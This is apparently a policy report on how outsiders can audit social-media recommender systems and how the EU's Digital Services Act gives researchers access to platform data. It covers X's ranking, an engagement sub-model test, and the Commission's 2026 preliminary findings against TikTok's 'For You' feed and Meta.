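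An audit of outputs compares the posts in a ranked feed with those in a baseline feed. With enough users, it can show that the whole system promotes a certain kind of post relative to the baseline, and by how much. It usually can't trace the effect to one sub-model.

X's promotion of conservative posts could have arisen in several ways:

- Conservative posts may really have drawn more replies, which had a large weight in 2023.
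- A sub-model may have overestimated the replies they would get.
- The retrieval stage may have brought in more of them from accounts people didn't follow.
- Engineers may have written a rule that favoured certain authors.

All four explanations would produce much the same feed. The large number of likes on ranked posts fits the first but does not exclude the others. To separate them, someone would have to compare predictions with outcomes or remove each component in turn. Outsiders made more progress with Facebook's job ads because they could change only the picture and see the audience change.

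Shiffman proposes a test of sub-models for which an auditor needs their scores as well as the finished feed. The auditor sorts posts by predicted engagement and calculates the share of harmful posts at each level. If 1% of posts in the lowest tenth are harmful and 6% in the highest tenth are, ranking by that prediction will promote harmful posts. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they disliked it. An accurate engagement model should therefore fail this test. A failure would show that the model's scores favour harmful posts, but not whether the cause was a shortcut or a badly chosen target.

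Evidence of an internal goal is harder to obtain, because a ranker with such a goal and one without it can behave the same until conditions change. Even if an auditor saw the feed adapt to a change, the response could have come from any part of the platform, including its staff.

### Access and enforcement under EU law

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks such as harm to elections or mental health. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list A/B test results among their examples of such data. Researchers who meet certain conditions can also get data that is already public on a platform. The law does not let researchers force a platform to run a new experiment, and a platform can object that a request would expose trade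 secrets.

Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors the data they need. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. The auditors check whether a platform has met its legal duties, which include assessing the risks of its own service, but they don't have to find out what a sub-model has learned.

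Much therefore depends on what a platform includes in its own assessment. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X has produced three annual risk reports, none of which assessed its chatbot Grok. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

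The Commission's first cases about feeds focused on features that keep people scrolling. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July it issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram that covered personalised recommendations as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

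On 6 November 2026 the Commission challenged a ranking system directly, announcing in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok's recommender could lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. An official called it the first case to deal directly with engagement-based recommendation, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

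One of the Commission's findings is that TikTok's system gives priority to viewing time even after users have asked to see less of something, as Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports. Someone who presses "not interested" on videos about dieting but keeps watching them will keep getting them. The Commission suggested that TikTok give more weight to stated preferences, test its algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time as a signal, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Without viewing time, the feed would depend more on likes and comments, which are also flawed signals.

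The DSA already entitles users to a feed not based on their profile, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, an official told mitk.am. The option therefore does little for the people the Commission is worried about. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

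By early December 2026 these cases had produced preliminary findings and proposed changes, but no fine over a recommender system. On 30 November the Commission made Meta's promises on reporting and appeals legally binding. The Commission's inquiry into the visibility of political content on Facebook and Instagram was still open, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.
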